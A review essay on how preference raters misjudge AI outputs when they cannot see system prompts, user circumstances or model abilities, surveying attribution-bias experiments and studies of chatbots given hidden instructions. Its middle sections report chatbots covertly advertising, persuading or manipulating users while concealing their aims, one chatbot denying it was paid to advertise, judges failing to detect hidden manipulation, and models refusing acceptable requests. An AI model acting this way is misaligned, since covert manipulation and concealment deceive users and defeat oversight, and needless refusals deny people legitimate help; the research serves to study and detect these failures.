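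Raters also learn about a model from selected outputs. Suppose a developer sends raters only the chatbot's detailed dosage answers, because those are the riskiest. After reading hundreds of them, a rater might conclude that the model gives detailed dosages to everyone. The rater would then reject such answers even if they applied Bayes' rule correctly to that belief.

### Crediting character instead of circumstances

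A rater who reads a curt reply may decide the model is lazy when in fact an operator has set a word limit. People tend to explain behaviour by the character or ability of whoever produced it and give too little weight to the situation, which psychologists call correspondence bias or the fundamental attribution error.

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) describes classic experiments in which subjects judged a person's true opinion from a speech or essay on a controversial topic. Some subjects learned that the writer or speaker had chosen which side to argue, and others that someone else had assigned it. A summary from Carleton College gives average ratings for essays about Fidel Castro, on a scale from 10 (against him) to 70 (for him). When writers had chosen their side, subjects rated the supporters at 59.6 and the opponents at 17.4. When the side was assigned, the ratings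 were 44.1 and 22.9, so about half the gap remained even though subjects knew the writers had no choice.

The remaining gap is not necessarily an error, because an assigned essay can still be evidence of its author's opinion, for example if people argue more persuasively for views they hold. The pattern appears robust. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful 2018 replication of a later study of this kind.

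*Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) used tasks in which the right adjustment was easier to calculate. Twenty-three staff members of a university admissions office judged nine fictional applicants to a business school. They saw each applicant's average grade, the average at the applicant's college and the difference between the two. The instructions said that the colleges were similar in quality and selectivity, so only the difference should have mattered. Yet the staff admitted 72% of applicants from colleges with high average grades and 12% of those from colleges with low ones. An applicant 0.3 points below average (on a four-point scale) at a college that graded leniently was slightly more likely to get in than one 0.3 points above average at a college that graded strictly (30% against 26%).

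When Swift and colleagues asked the staff directly, their average answer was that the college's average grade was about as important as the applicant's own. They seem to have known that it mattered but failed to use it properly. They might also have assumed, despite the instructions, that colleges with higher grades had better students. To rule this out, Swift and colleagues ran another test in which 156 online participants bet on which contestants would be best at guessing people's weight. A random half of the contestants had earned a point in the previous round for any guess within 30 pounds, while the others had to be within 4 pounds. The participants knew this and could see every guess, but 81% of the contestants they bet on came from the half with the 30-pound limit.

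The size of the error varied. In a third study, 129 executives rated airport managers for promotion. Among managers who had raised punctuality by five percentage points, those at airports that were already punctual scored 5.84 out of 7, and those at less punctual airports scored 5.19. The difference was clear but much smaller than in admissions. The error made little difference to the weight-guessing bets, because the contestants whom participants chose got 3.56 of 10 guesses right in the next round, against 3.67 for the most accurate contestants. Records from four business schools showed a similar advantage for applicants from lenient colleges, although Swift and colleagues could not rule out that admissions offices lacked data on average grades or that these colleges differed in some unmeasured way.

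All the evaluators in the experiments could see the relevant circumstances, in the same units as the performance. Raters who cannot see a system prompt have to infer the circumstances before they can allow for them. If they were shown the prompt, they would not need to infer them, but they could still give the prompt too little weight.

Raters can make this error even when both replies answer the same prompt. If an operator has set a hidden word limit and only one reply stays within it, a rater who attributes that reply's brevity to laziness will prefer the one that exceeded the limit.

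### What reduces the errors

Seeing every case helped most. In Enke's control group, where subjects saw a number in place of each missing one, 80% typically gave exactly the right estimate. The benefit was smaller in the investment game, where subjects who saw all past projects came closer to the correct rate without reaching it. For a rater, the equivalent of seeing every case would be seeing the hidden prompt, or perhaps the model's answers to the same question under several prompts.

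Feedback did not help in Enke's experiment. He gave 75 subjects six extra tasks and told them after each round the true averages and how much their estimates would have earned. They neglected the missing numbers just as much in the next eight tasks. Such feedback is hard to learn from because even a perfectly reasoned estimate can miss the true average by chance. Raters usually get even less feedback than Enke's subjects did.

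Simpler problems reduced neglect without eliminating it. Enke used two sets of numbers in which a missing low number was always exactly 70, and varied only how hard the visible numbers were to average. With the easier set, neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (complete neglect). Subjects busy with the arithmetic seem to have had less attention left for what was missing. Barron and colleagues found a similar effect when they used two dice instead of three. On their scale, where 0 is naive and 1 is Bayesian, the average rose from about −0.1 to about 0.3. If the same holds for rating, raters who have to check the facts in two long research reports may be less likely to wonder what instructions lay behind them than raters comparing two short replies. Swift and colleagues cite earlier research in which stressed, distracted or busy people were more prone to the correspondence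 bias.

The evidence on reminders is mixed. When Enke added a line telling subjects to pay attention to the numbers they could not see, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Barron and colleagues had one group read leading questions before investing and gave another group a table showing how many projects past investors had funded, but neither change made subjects less naive. The results likely differ because Enke's subjects could easily correct their estimates once they remembered the missing numbers, while the investors still had a difficult calculation to do. Raters are probably more like the investors. If a note reminded them that the model may have had instructions they cannot see, they would still have to work out which of many possible instructions fits the output.

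Paying people for accuracy did not eliminate the errors, though these experiments cannot show whether it reduced them. Enke paid up to €18 for an accurate estimate, and subjects who had to infer the missing numbers could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, compared with €10.32 in the control group. Barron and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold after the tenth round, and the gap between the groups remained. But everyone's stakes rose together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of money from that of practice. Discussion between raters might not help much either. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, subjects saw the estimates of two others who had received the same information, and most kept their own.

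### How trained raters might differ

The subjects in most of these experiments completed between eight and twenty tasks, but a professional rater may judge thousands of outputs. Experience could teach raters to recognise typical signs of a system prompt, especially if they sometimes see the prompts as well. Experience alone is less likely to help. In the experiment by Aina and colleagues, subjects who saw each ball became no more accurate over ten rounds without feedback. In the investment game, the difference between the groups grew as subjects gathered more results. The admissions staff had worked in the field for more than five years on average, but people in that job rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

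Raters also face a harder problem than most of these subjects did. The experimenters explained exactly how the computers voted, how the bags were filled or which numbers were missing, whereas raters have to guess the equivalent facts.

On the other hand, raters work with language, and people have far more practice inferring context from language than from coloured balls. Someone who overhears one side of a phone call can often guess what the other person is asking, without calculating any probabilities. A rater who reads "I can only help with questions about your booking" might recognise an operator's restriction just as easily. An unexplained hint or an unusually short answer lacks such familiar wording, so raters seem more likely to make the errors from these experiments when judging those outputs.

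## Can people tell what hidden instructions an AI was given?

No experiment seems to have measured how well raters infer a hidden prompt while they label preference pairs for training. In the closest ones, people read a chatbot's answers without seeing its instructions, which is more like a rater's position than the experiments with coloured balls or college applicants. These studies had other aims, such as testing whether a chatbot can advertise products or change political opinions, and most of their participants were users talking to the chatbot.

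If someone asks a chatbot for a running plan and the answer recommends a brand of shoes, a reader may notice that the brand is out of place, work out that somebody instructed the chatbot to promote it, or give the answer a lower rating. These three outcomes are easy to confuse in this research, but any of them can happen without the others. A reader might dislike the plug without wondering where it came from, or recognise it as an advertisement and still find the answer useful. A preference label records only the rating, so it doesn't show whether the reader noticed the plug or suspected an instruction behind it.

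### Advertisements that passed for advice

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot website that resembled ChatGPT and told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. The participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning a trip or drafting a cover letter. Some used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used one with a hidden prompt to mention an assigned product "subtly and smoothly" in a positive light, with a link, whenever the product was relevant. Some of these participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link beside each answer that contained an advertisement. Each of the three versions ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30 people.

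The chatbot advertised products 7.87 times per conversation on average. In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Many had another explanation. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Another thought a mention of Marvel suited the story they were writing. Some took the links for references and concluded that the chatbot drew on credible sources.

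In Bayesian terms, these participants believed that a chatbot without special instructions would probably have named the same brands, so the brands were not evidence of a hidden prompt. A more experienced participant thought the opposite and called the instruction "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". The participants used the same kind of reasoning but reached different conclusions because they had different ideas of how chatbots normally behave.

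Participants rated the chatbot before the questionnaire mentioned advertising. GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements received the highest ratings of all six versions for credibility, helpfulness, relevance and convincingness, ahead of GPT-4o without advertisements. The "Sponsored" label lowered its ratings on every scale, but the labelled version still scored higher than the one without advertisements on credibility and helpfulness. About half of the participants shown the label said they never noticed it, which probably weakened its effect. The groups were small, so some differences may be due to chance. Still, the ratings give no sign that people marked GPT-4o down for following a hidden instruction to sell them things.

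Most of the criticism came after the questionnaire asked about products and advertising. Participants then called advertising in chatbots manipulative, biased or intrusive. These objections had not lowered their ratings, apparently because they had not connected advertising with the answers they saw.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge answers to 80 standard test questions, and it scored the advertising version lower in every category. This does not prove that a model judge is more sensitive to advertising than a person, because a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote those answers without tailoring the products to a user. A product recommendation is also harder to fit into an answer to a test question than into a holiday plan.

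### Manipulative and neutral replies side by side

An interview study by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *The Siren Song of LLMs*, comes closest to a rater's task. The researchers showed 34 regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 29, eleven requests with two replies each, only one of which contained a manipulative pattern. They wrote both replies and based the manipulative ones on real incidents. In one case, a user has stopped taking their medication and feels that they are on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply congratulates them, while the neutral one urges them to speak to a healthcare provider.

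For each pair, the interviewer first asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive, and later which reply the participant preferred. Participants noticed about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, or 68%. Shi and colleagues also give a higher figure of 83% (310 of 374 comparisons), which probably includes people who recognised a pattern only after the interviewer explained it. For example, 17 participants noticed excessive flattery, but the later analysis counts 25 who recognised it.

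Some patterns were much easier to notice than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 found unrequested product recommendations manipulative and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor, but only 19 noticed when responses were needlessly long.

The result for product recommendations is surprising because many participants in the advertising study had missed them. The results may differ because the question about manipulation put people on their guard and the neutral reply showed them the same advice without the products.

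Participants who recognised a manipulative pattern still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18%). Only one of the 31 who recognised the product recommendations preferred that reply, but 8 of the 25 who recognised the flattery did. Ten of 19 preferred a reply that summarised an article from behind a paywall, and one of them admitted that the practice might be bad for society. These are differences in taste rather than inference errors, since the participants knew what they were choosing. The rate may be higher among raters, who would not normally have just answered a question about manipulation.

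The study provides less evidence on whether people can identify an instruction, because the replies had no hidden prompt. For the false counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. For a reply with dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People who notice the same oddity can therefore disagree about whether it reflects somebody's decision or the model's own character. Confusing the two is central to the attribution error. Blaming the model for the references was reasonable, though, since language models are known for inventing them.

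### Covert persuasion

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured whether hidden instructions to an AI change what people believe. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six groups, hidden instructions gave the model an aim and told it to hide this from the user. With a lonely user, the aim might be harmful, such as increasing their dependence on the chatbot, or benign, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. In the other two groups, the model had instructions to stay neutral.

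Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved by about 10 points when the model had a harmful aim, compared with 1.4 in the neutral groups. Benign aims had a smaller effect than harmful ones, although the model could use the same tactics for both. Giving the model a profile of the participant made no significant difference.

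How much a chatbot changes people's beliefs doesn't show whether they noticed it steering them, since they can notice and still be convinced, or notice nothing and keep their opinion. Language that looks manipulative is also a poor guide to how much a conversation influenced someone. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the conversations with prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.14.

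An AI may also influence people while leaving few signs in its wording. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AIs with hidden aims pushed participants towards harmful financial and emotional choices. AIs given only the aims were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. A reader looking for guilt trips or false urgency could easily miss such an aim.

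A much longer experiment found only a small effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot they had already used for four weeks. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, its users' attitudes had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged people's views moved their attitudes 0.36 standard deviations.

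Participants had little to notice, so the small effect does not mean that they saw through the chatbot. Basic income never came up for 40% of them. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but the subject came up in an average of only 3.0 conversations over the whole period when the chatbot argued for the policy and 1.8 when it argued against. Velez and colleagues also had another model check whether each mention seemed natural, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. A rater shown a random one of these conversations would usually see no sign of the instruction.

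The open conversation shows that people can change their minds even when a chatbot is plainly arguing with them. But it was far more concentrated than the covert version, so comparing the two cannot show whether secrecy itself strengthens or weakens persuasion.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which a writing assistant configured to favour one viewpoint changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. As with the other persuasion studies, a change of attitude does not show whether the writers noticed the assistant's slant.

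### Automated judges

Language models increasingly rate AI answers, and Srivastav and colleagues tested whether they can detect hidden aims. The researchers set up two small models to manipulate users in ten ways, including covert product promotion, false claims of expertise and emotional pressure, but only when certain topics arose. The two models answered 4,000 prompts, and half of the answers were manipulative. The judging models saw each prompt and answer but not the instructions. In one test they knew which kind of manipulation to look for, in another they had definitions of all ten kinds, and in a third they had only a general description of hidden manipulation.

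| Judge | Knew which kind to look for | Had all ten definitions | Had no definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | Missed 12%, false alarms 10% | Missed 9%, false alarms 29% | Missed 20%, false alarms 19% |
| **GPT-5.4** | Missed 18%, false alarms 11% | Missed 18%, false alarms 21% | Missed 27%, false alarms 10% |
| **o3** | Missed 22%, false alarms 10% | Missed 33%, false alarms 13% | Missed 52%, false alarms 3% |

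Raters who do not know what a system prompt might contain are in the same position as the models in the last column, which were given no definitions. Without them, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless ones. These models are no longer the newest, but within the test, later releases and models designed for reasoning were not reliably better. Srivastav and colleagues read the written reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it frequently explained manipulative answers away as benign, much as participants in the advertising study had done with the brands.

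If manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate judge is wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are manipulative. At the average rates in the table, GPT-4.1 would catch 44 of them when given definitions of what to look for, but it would also flag 95 of the 950 harmless answers, so only 32% of its flags would be correct. Without definitions, only 18% would be correct. A human rater with similar error rates who marked down every suspicious answer would mostly penalise harmless ones.

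The results do not show whether people or machines are better at spotting the patterns. Interview participants missed about 32% of the patterns before any explanation, which is within the range of miss rates for the automated judges that had no definitions. But the participants read different answers and saw a neutral reply alongside each one, and the 32% does not include the times they wrongly suspected a neutral reply. Three people checked about a tenth of the labels in the automated test and largely agreed with one another, but two of them were among the researchers and so knew what to look for.

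### When detection succeeds

People notice a hidden instruction most easily when it makes the model do something that the request does not explain. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues contrast this episode with subtler persuasion. In the advertising study, one participant objected when the chatbot added a promotion for the design website Canva to their cover letter. A brand in a list of useful websites attracted less suspicion.

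Hidden instructions are harder to detect when they tell the model to do more of something it already does. Several participants interviewed by Shi and colleagues took praise for ordinary politeness and length for thoroughness. If most chatbots flatter their users anyway, flattery is weak evidence of a special instruction. The participants may have been right that the praise was ordinary and still have underestimated how it affected them.

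Experience with chatbots helps people notice some clues and makes others harder to spot. One participant recognised the dubious references at once because ChatGPT had given her similar ones before. But familiarity with chatbots can make agreement and compliments seem normal. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge had no clear relation to how many patterns they noticed.

Hidden instructions may be harder to detect in a more capable model. Participants shown unlabelled advertisements felt most positive about the products when GPT-4o recommended them and most negative when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 also struggled to stop advertising when users asked it to, whereas GPT-4o tended to prioritise the user's request.

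Most of these experiments used instructions that worked against the user and that the model had to conceal. An ordinary system prompt may do neither. When the homework assistant gives a hint, a rater will easily notice that the answer is incomplete but may not identify the reason. Identifying the tutoring instruction should lead the rater to raise their rating, whereas identifying a hidden advertisement would probably lead them to lower it. Studies of manipulation hardly test instructions that should raise a rating, so even if people in those studies often noticed the manipulation, that would not show that raters can judge tutoring hints correctly.

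### From users to raters

The studies differ in how closely they resemble the work of a rater who compares two outputs.

| Study | Who judged | What they saw | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Users | Their own conversation with one chatbot | Ratings of the chatbot, and whether users noticed products |
| Shi and colleagues | Readers | Two written replies, one manipulative | Recognition, then preference |
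| Shen and colleagues | Users | Their own conversation with one chatbot | Belief change |
| Velez and colleagues | Users | Weeks of their own conversations | Attitude change |
| Srivastav and colleagues | Language models | One prompt and answer | Whether the judge flagged manipulation |

Users have an advantage over raters because they know what they wanted, so they can tell when an answer serves a different goal. They also see many answers from the same model. In the advertising study, one user became suspicious when the chatbot mentioned the same seafood company for the third time, and the user asked whether it was a "spokesbot". A rater who sees a single exchange may take one mention of a brand for a coincidence. Repetition also helped Chen and colleagues identify copied system prompts by machine.

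Users can also question the chatbot, which raters who read a finished conversation cannot do. About 18 people in the advertising study asked it about the advertisements, but a chatbot's answers are not always reliable. One participant complained that it had at first denied being paid to advertise.

However, raters see two outputs, and comparing them can help reveal manipulation. One participant found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming but felt deceived once she compared it with the more cautious reply. But Shi and colleagues included a reply without manipulation in every pair. In most preference pairs, both outputs share a hidden prompt, so both may follow it, for example by recommending the same shoes.

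Sometimes only one output will show the effect of a hidden instruction. When Tang and colleagues ran their advertising chatbot on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, the assigned product appeared in 433 of the answers. The other 567 had no advertisement, even though the instruction was still in place. An answer without the product therefore reduces the odds of an advertising instruction by at most 43%. If a rater sees one answer with the product and one without, the second doesn't prove that the first was a coincidence.

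Ratings of a whole chatbot also cannot predict which of two answers a person would choose. The users who rated GPT-4o with advertisements most highly had not seen the ordinary version and might have preferred its answers if they had. In the interviews, almost everyone who recognised the product recommendations chose the reply without them, but the interviewer had just asked about manipulation, which may have influenced their choice. An experiment could test this by showing raters the same pairs of answers, with and without advertisements, and asking only half the raters about manipulation before they choose.

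## How ratings change when the missing context is supplied

Researchers can measure the effect of missing context by keeping an output the same, changing what raters know about it, and comparing the ratings. They don't need to find out what raters infer.

A change in the ratings can reflect both sources of error in the pharmacist example, poor inference and missing information. How much each contributes depends on what information the model had. If the model wrote an answer without access to a fact, the answer adds no evidence about that fact beyond what the user's message provides. Even an ideal evaluator could not have inferred the fact from the answer, so any change in the rating reflects missing information.

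### The user's circumstances

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone in debt or with a chronic illness. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects safety ratings. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money, with no details about the user. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and poor health.

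OpenAI's o3, a language model, rated the safety of the same answers from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular clients. It based each rating on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, regardless of which model wrote them or whether they concerned health or money. For users of medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower than it did for a generic user, and financial advice scored about the same. For the least vulnerable users, the answers scored between 5 and 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, slightly too strict.

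The models wrote their answers without any information about the clients, which accounts for the whole gap. The gap does not measure how many preference labels would change, because if a client's profile lowers both answers' scores by two points, the preference stays the same. The scores of all three models fell by similar amounts, so a comparison between them might have come out the same.

Users often mention some of their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second test in which the question included one, three or five facts about the client, and the models wrote new answers. With these facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4 when o3 knew the full profile, but it was still about a point lower than when o3 did not. The facts that users said they would probably disclose were mostly the ones that professionals considered important,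 and it made no significant difference which of the two lists the facts came from. A rater who reads everything the user typed can therefore still lack facts that affect the answer's safety.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they warn that the exact scores depend on the instructions, the scale and the choice of evaluator. A profile full of debts and illnesses may also lead a model to give a lower score simply by drawing attention to risk.

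*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired harmful-looking requests with descriptions of who was asking and why. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark, each of the 450 requests has one context that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe, and about 21 people judged each pairing of request and context. Context affected their judgments to a statistically significant degree (p < 0.0001).

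That p-value means that chance is a very unlikely explanation, but it does not measure the size of the effect. The researchers also made an effect easy to find by writing contexts that were clearly safe or unsafe. Most of the context that raters lack in ordinary work will matter less.

### The user's purpose

The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure, which raters usually don't know. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, collected 3,580 questions from five sets used to test language models. Three language models all labeled 1,881 of the questions as needing more context. For each of these, a language model wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions, such as whether the user was learning a programming tool for work or as a hobby. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers to serve as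 the user's context.

Malaviya and colleagues had pairs of models answer the original questions without this context. Evaluators then compared the answers, some seeing only the question and others also seeing the context. Three people or five language models judged each pair.

| Models compared | People, without context | People, with context | Language models, without context | Language models, with context |
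|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 39% / 53% | 54% / 46% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B** | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 47% / 47% | 45% / 55% |
| **Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large** | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 55% / 39% | 47% / 53% |

Each percentage is the share of questions on which a majority of evaluators preferred that model, and the remaining questions were ties. Context reversed the winner in two of the three comparisons judged by language models and broke a near tie in the third. It reversed none of the comparisons judged by people, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9 as ties became more common. Each figure for the human evaluators comes from fewer than 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the study could have missed a moderate change.

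People reversed their preference in two comparisons when the models also received the context and wrote new answers. GPT-4o, for example, had lost to Gemini without the context but won by 53% to 33% with it. Because the answers were different, these reversals also reflect how well each model used the context.

Malaviya and colleagues report that context raised agreement between evaluators, measured as the average share who side with the majority, by 3 to 10 percentage points. When the answers stayed the same, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points among language models but by only 3 to 5 among people, and none of the human increases was statistically significant. Human agreement was also low, at 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 75% with it. Three people who picked one of two answers at random would average 75%, or 63% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time.

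Agreement may have been low partly because both answers often suited the user equally well. When the answers met different numbers of the user's requirements, people who knew the context reached 79% to 82% agreement. People who saw the context also checked each answer against each requirement before giving an overall preference, while the others gave only an overall preference. This checking could also have made their judgments more uniform, even if the context itself had little effect.

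When given context, evaluators were also 5 to 7 points less likely to justify a choice by surface features such as style, tone or length. Raters who do not know what an answer is for may rely on how it reads, which would give polished answers an advantage.

### When the model has the context and the rater does not

Malaviya and colleagues tested three conditions, in which the context was available to nobody, only to the evaluators, or to both the evaluators and the models. They did not test the case in which only the model has the context, which is the situation of a rater who cannot see the system prompt.

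Raters could make larger errors than those tested when they judge answers tailored to facts they can't see. Such an answer can look fussy beside a generic one, like the hotel request for a refrigerator, but it also contains clues to the hidden fact.

An experiment could show the same tailored answers to two groups of raters but give only one group the context. The difference between their labels would measure the total error from hiding the context. If the group without the context also guessed it before choosing, researchers could compare those guesses with what an ideal rater would conclude and estimate how much of the error came from poor inference.

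### Whether language models can stand in for people

Language models are cheap evaluators, but they may respond to context differently from people. In Malaviya and colleagues' comparisons, the models changed their verdicts more than people did when context was added, perhaps because they systematically check an answer against each stated requirement. People may weigh the requirements more loosely or forget some of them.

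In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the details of moral dilemmas and compared the judgments of 22 language models with those of people in a survey. Nearly all the models changed their judgments with the details, but the details that affected models most were different from those that affected people most. A model that agreed with people on the basic dilemma did not necessarily change its judgments in the same way they did.

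On *CASE-Bench*, which gives every request a context, seven language models matched the human majority in 78% to 89% of cases. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in safe contexts, where some commercial models refused requests that people considered acceptable. The two-point fall that Kempermann and colleagues measured with o3 is therefore good evidence that circumstances can matter, but human raters might have lowered their scores by more or less.

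### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters may also misjudge the abilities of the model they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who sees a clip of each prefers the short road because the car in the clip drives it perfectly. If the trained car is less skilful than the rater assumes, it may take the same road and drive off the edge.

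An earlier model of preferences by Knox and colleagues assumes that raters judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the agent the rater imagines. Their formula uses the *advantage* of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, minus what it could expect from its usual behaviour in the same situation. The rater gives each clip a score S by adding up the advantages of its actions, as they would be for the imagined agent, with less weight on later ones. The probability that the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then:

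P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(αS₁) / (exp(αS₁) + exp(αS₂))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with α measuring how reliably the rater picks the clip with the higher score.

Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while after a risky one the agent either wins 1 or loses 1. A rater who thinks the agent will win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With α = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, they choose it 69% of the time. If the agent really wins only 30% of the time, the action is worth −0.4, and a rater who knew this would choose it 40% of the time. The mistaken belief makes the rater choose the gamble more often than not, and training on these labels would encourage an agent to take gambles that it usually loses.

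Dandekar and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from such a mistake. Let δ be the error in the rater's estimate of the total reward that follows one action in one situation. They measure this error against the ideal belief, meaning the one whose labels would lead to the best possible agent after training. Then:

return with the mistaken belief ≥ return with the ideal belief − δ / (1 − γ)

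Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent loses at most δ from a wrong preference each time it reaches the situation in question, and the weights of all the steps it could spend there add up to 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this total is 10, so an error of 2 can cause a loss of at most 20, and the agent can lose that much only if it is in the situation at every step. If the situation accounts for 5% of the total weight, the loss is at most 1. An error too small to change which action looks best causes no loss.

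The proof makes the strong assumptions that raters compare single actions without random mistakes, and that training produces an agent that follows every label exactly and treats each situation separately. A language model generalises from the prompts in its training data to new ones, so a mistaken label can affect its behaviour in situations that no rater considered. The formula shows how a false belief can cause damage, but it gives no upper limit on that damage for a language model.

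Dandekar and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in a simulation. An agent crossed a grid towards a goal worth 200 points while avoiding two cliff squares that cost 200. It sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters labelled its paths based on how often they assumed it did so. When the agent never moved at random, the average return was 7.9 if the raters' beliefs were correct and 3.5 if they thought half its moves were random. Correct beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception moved at random 10% of the time, and did better when the raters believed it never did (3.1 against 1.5).

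Another experiment tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect the labels they give. Participants learned that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

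People who had watched the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had watched good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about two times in three. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either.

The researchers analysed 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many of the others had failed attention checks, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. A video of a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. In GPT-4's ratings of the written comments, participants who saw the crash had a lower opinion of the car, which supports the intended explanation but does not rule out general caution.

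The three groups gave different labels to the same clips, which shows that beliefs about an agent can influence labels. The experiment does not test whether accurate information would improve the labels, because neither video showed how well the car would drive after training.

### When extra information misleads

Information about a model can also distort a rating. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to use for three tasks, including writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. Participants first read a page introducing their model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

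Before using the model, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it, even though the people who expected too much had weaker models on average than those who expected too little.

The description did not significantly affect the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5. Quality depended on the model people actually used. Their impressions changed with whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, not with the quality of the results. GPT-5's scores correlated only modestly with those of human raters (0.30), so measurement error may have hidden some of the link between quality and impressions.

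Participants formed an impression of a whole model by using it, and each saw different outputs, so the study does not show how a false description would affect the choice between two fixed answers. Morabito and colleagues still recommend that anyone who collects preferences either hide the models' identities or measure what people expect of the models.

Dandekar and colleagues, by contrast, suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different facts. Knowing which model wrote an acronym can only bias a rater, since the model's name does not make the acronym any funnier. But a car's skill affects which route it should learn to take. Similarly, deleting old files directly may be better for a language model that rarely makes mistakes, while a less reliable one should make a backup first.

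### Raters without a stable preference

All these experiments assume that raters would have a definite preference if they knew the facts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any real opinion. Converse (1964), for example, found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

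Disagreement between raters need not mean that they lack a fact, because even a single rater can be inconsistent. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated the harmfulness of requests that included three pairs with the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

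The less consistent half of the raters in the second dataset judged requests to be less harmful than the more consistent half did, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

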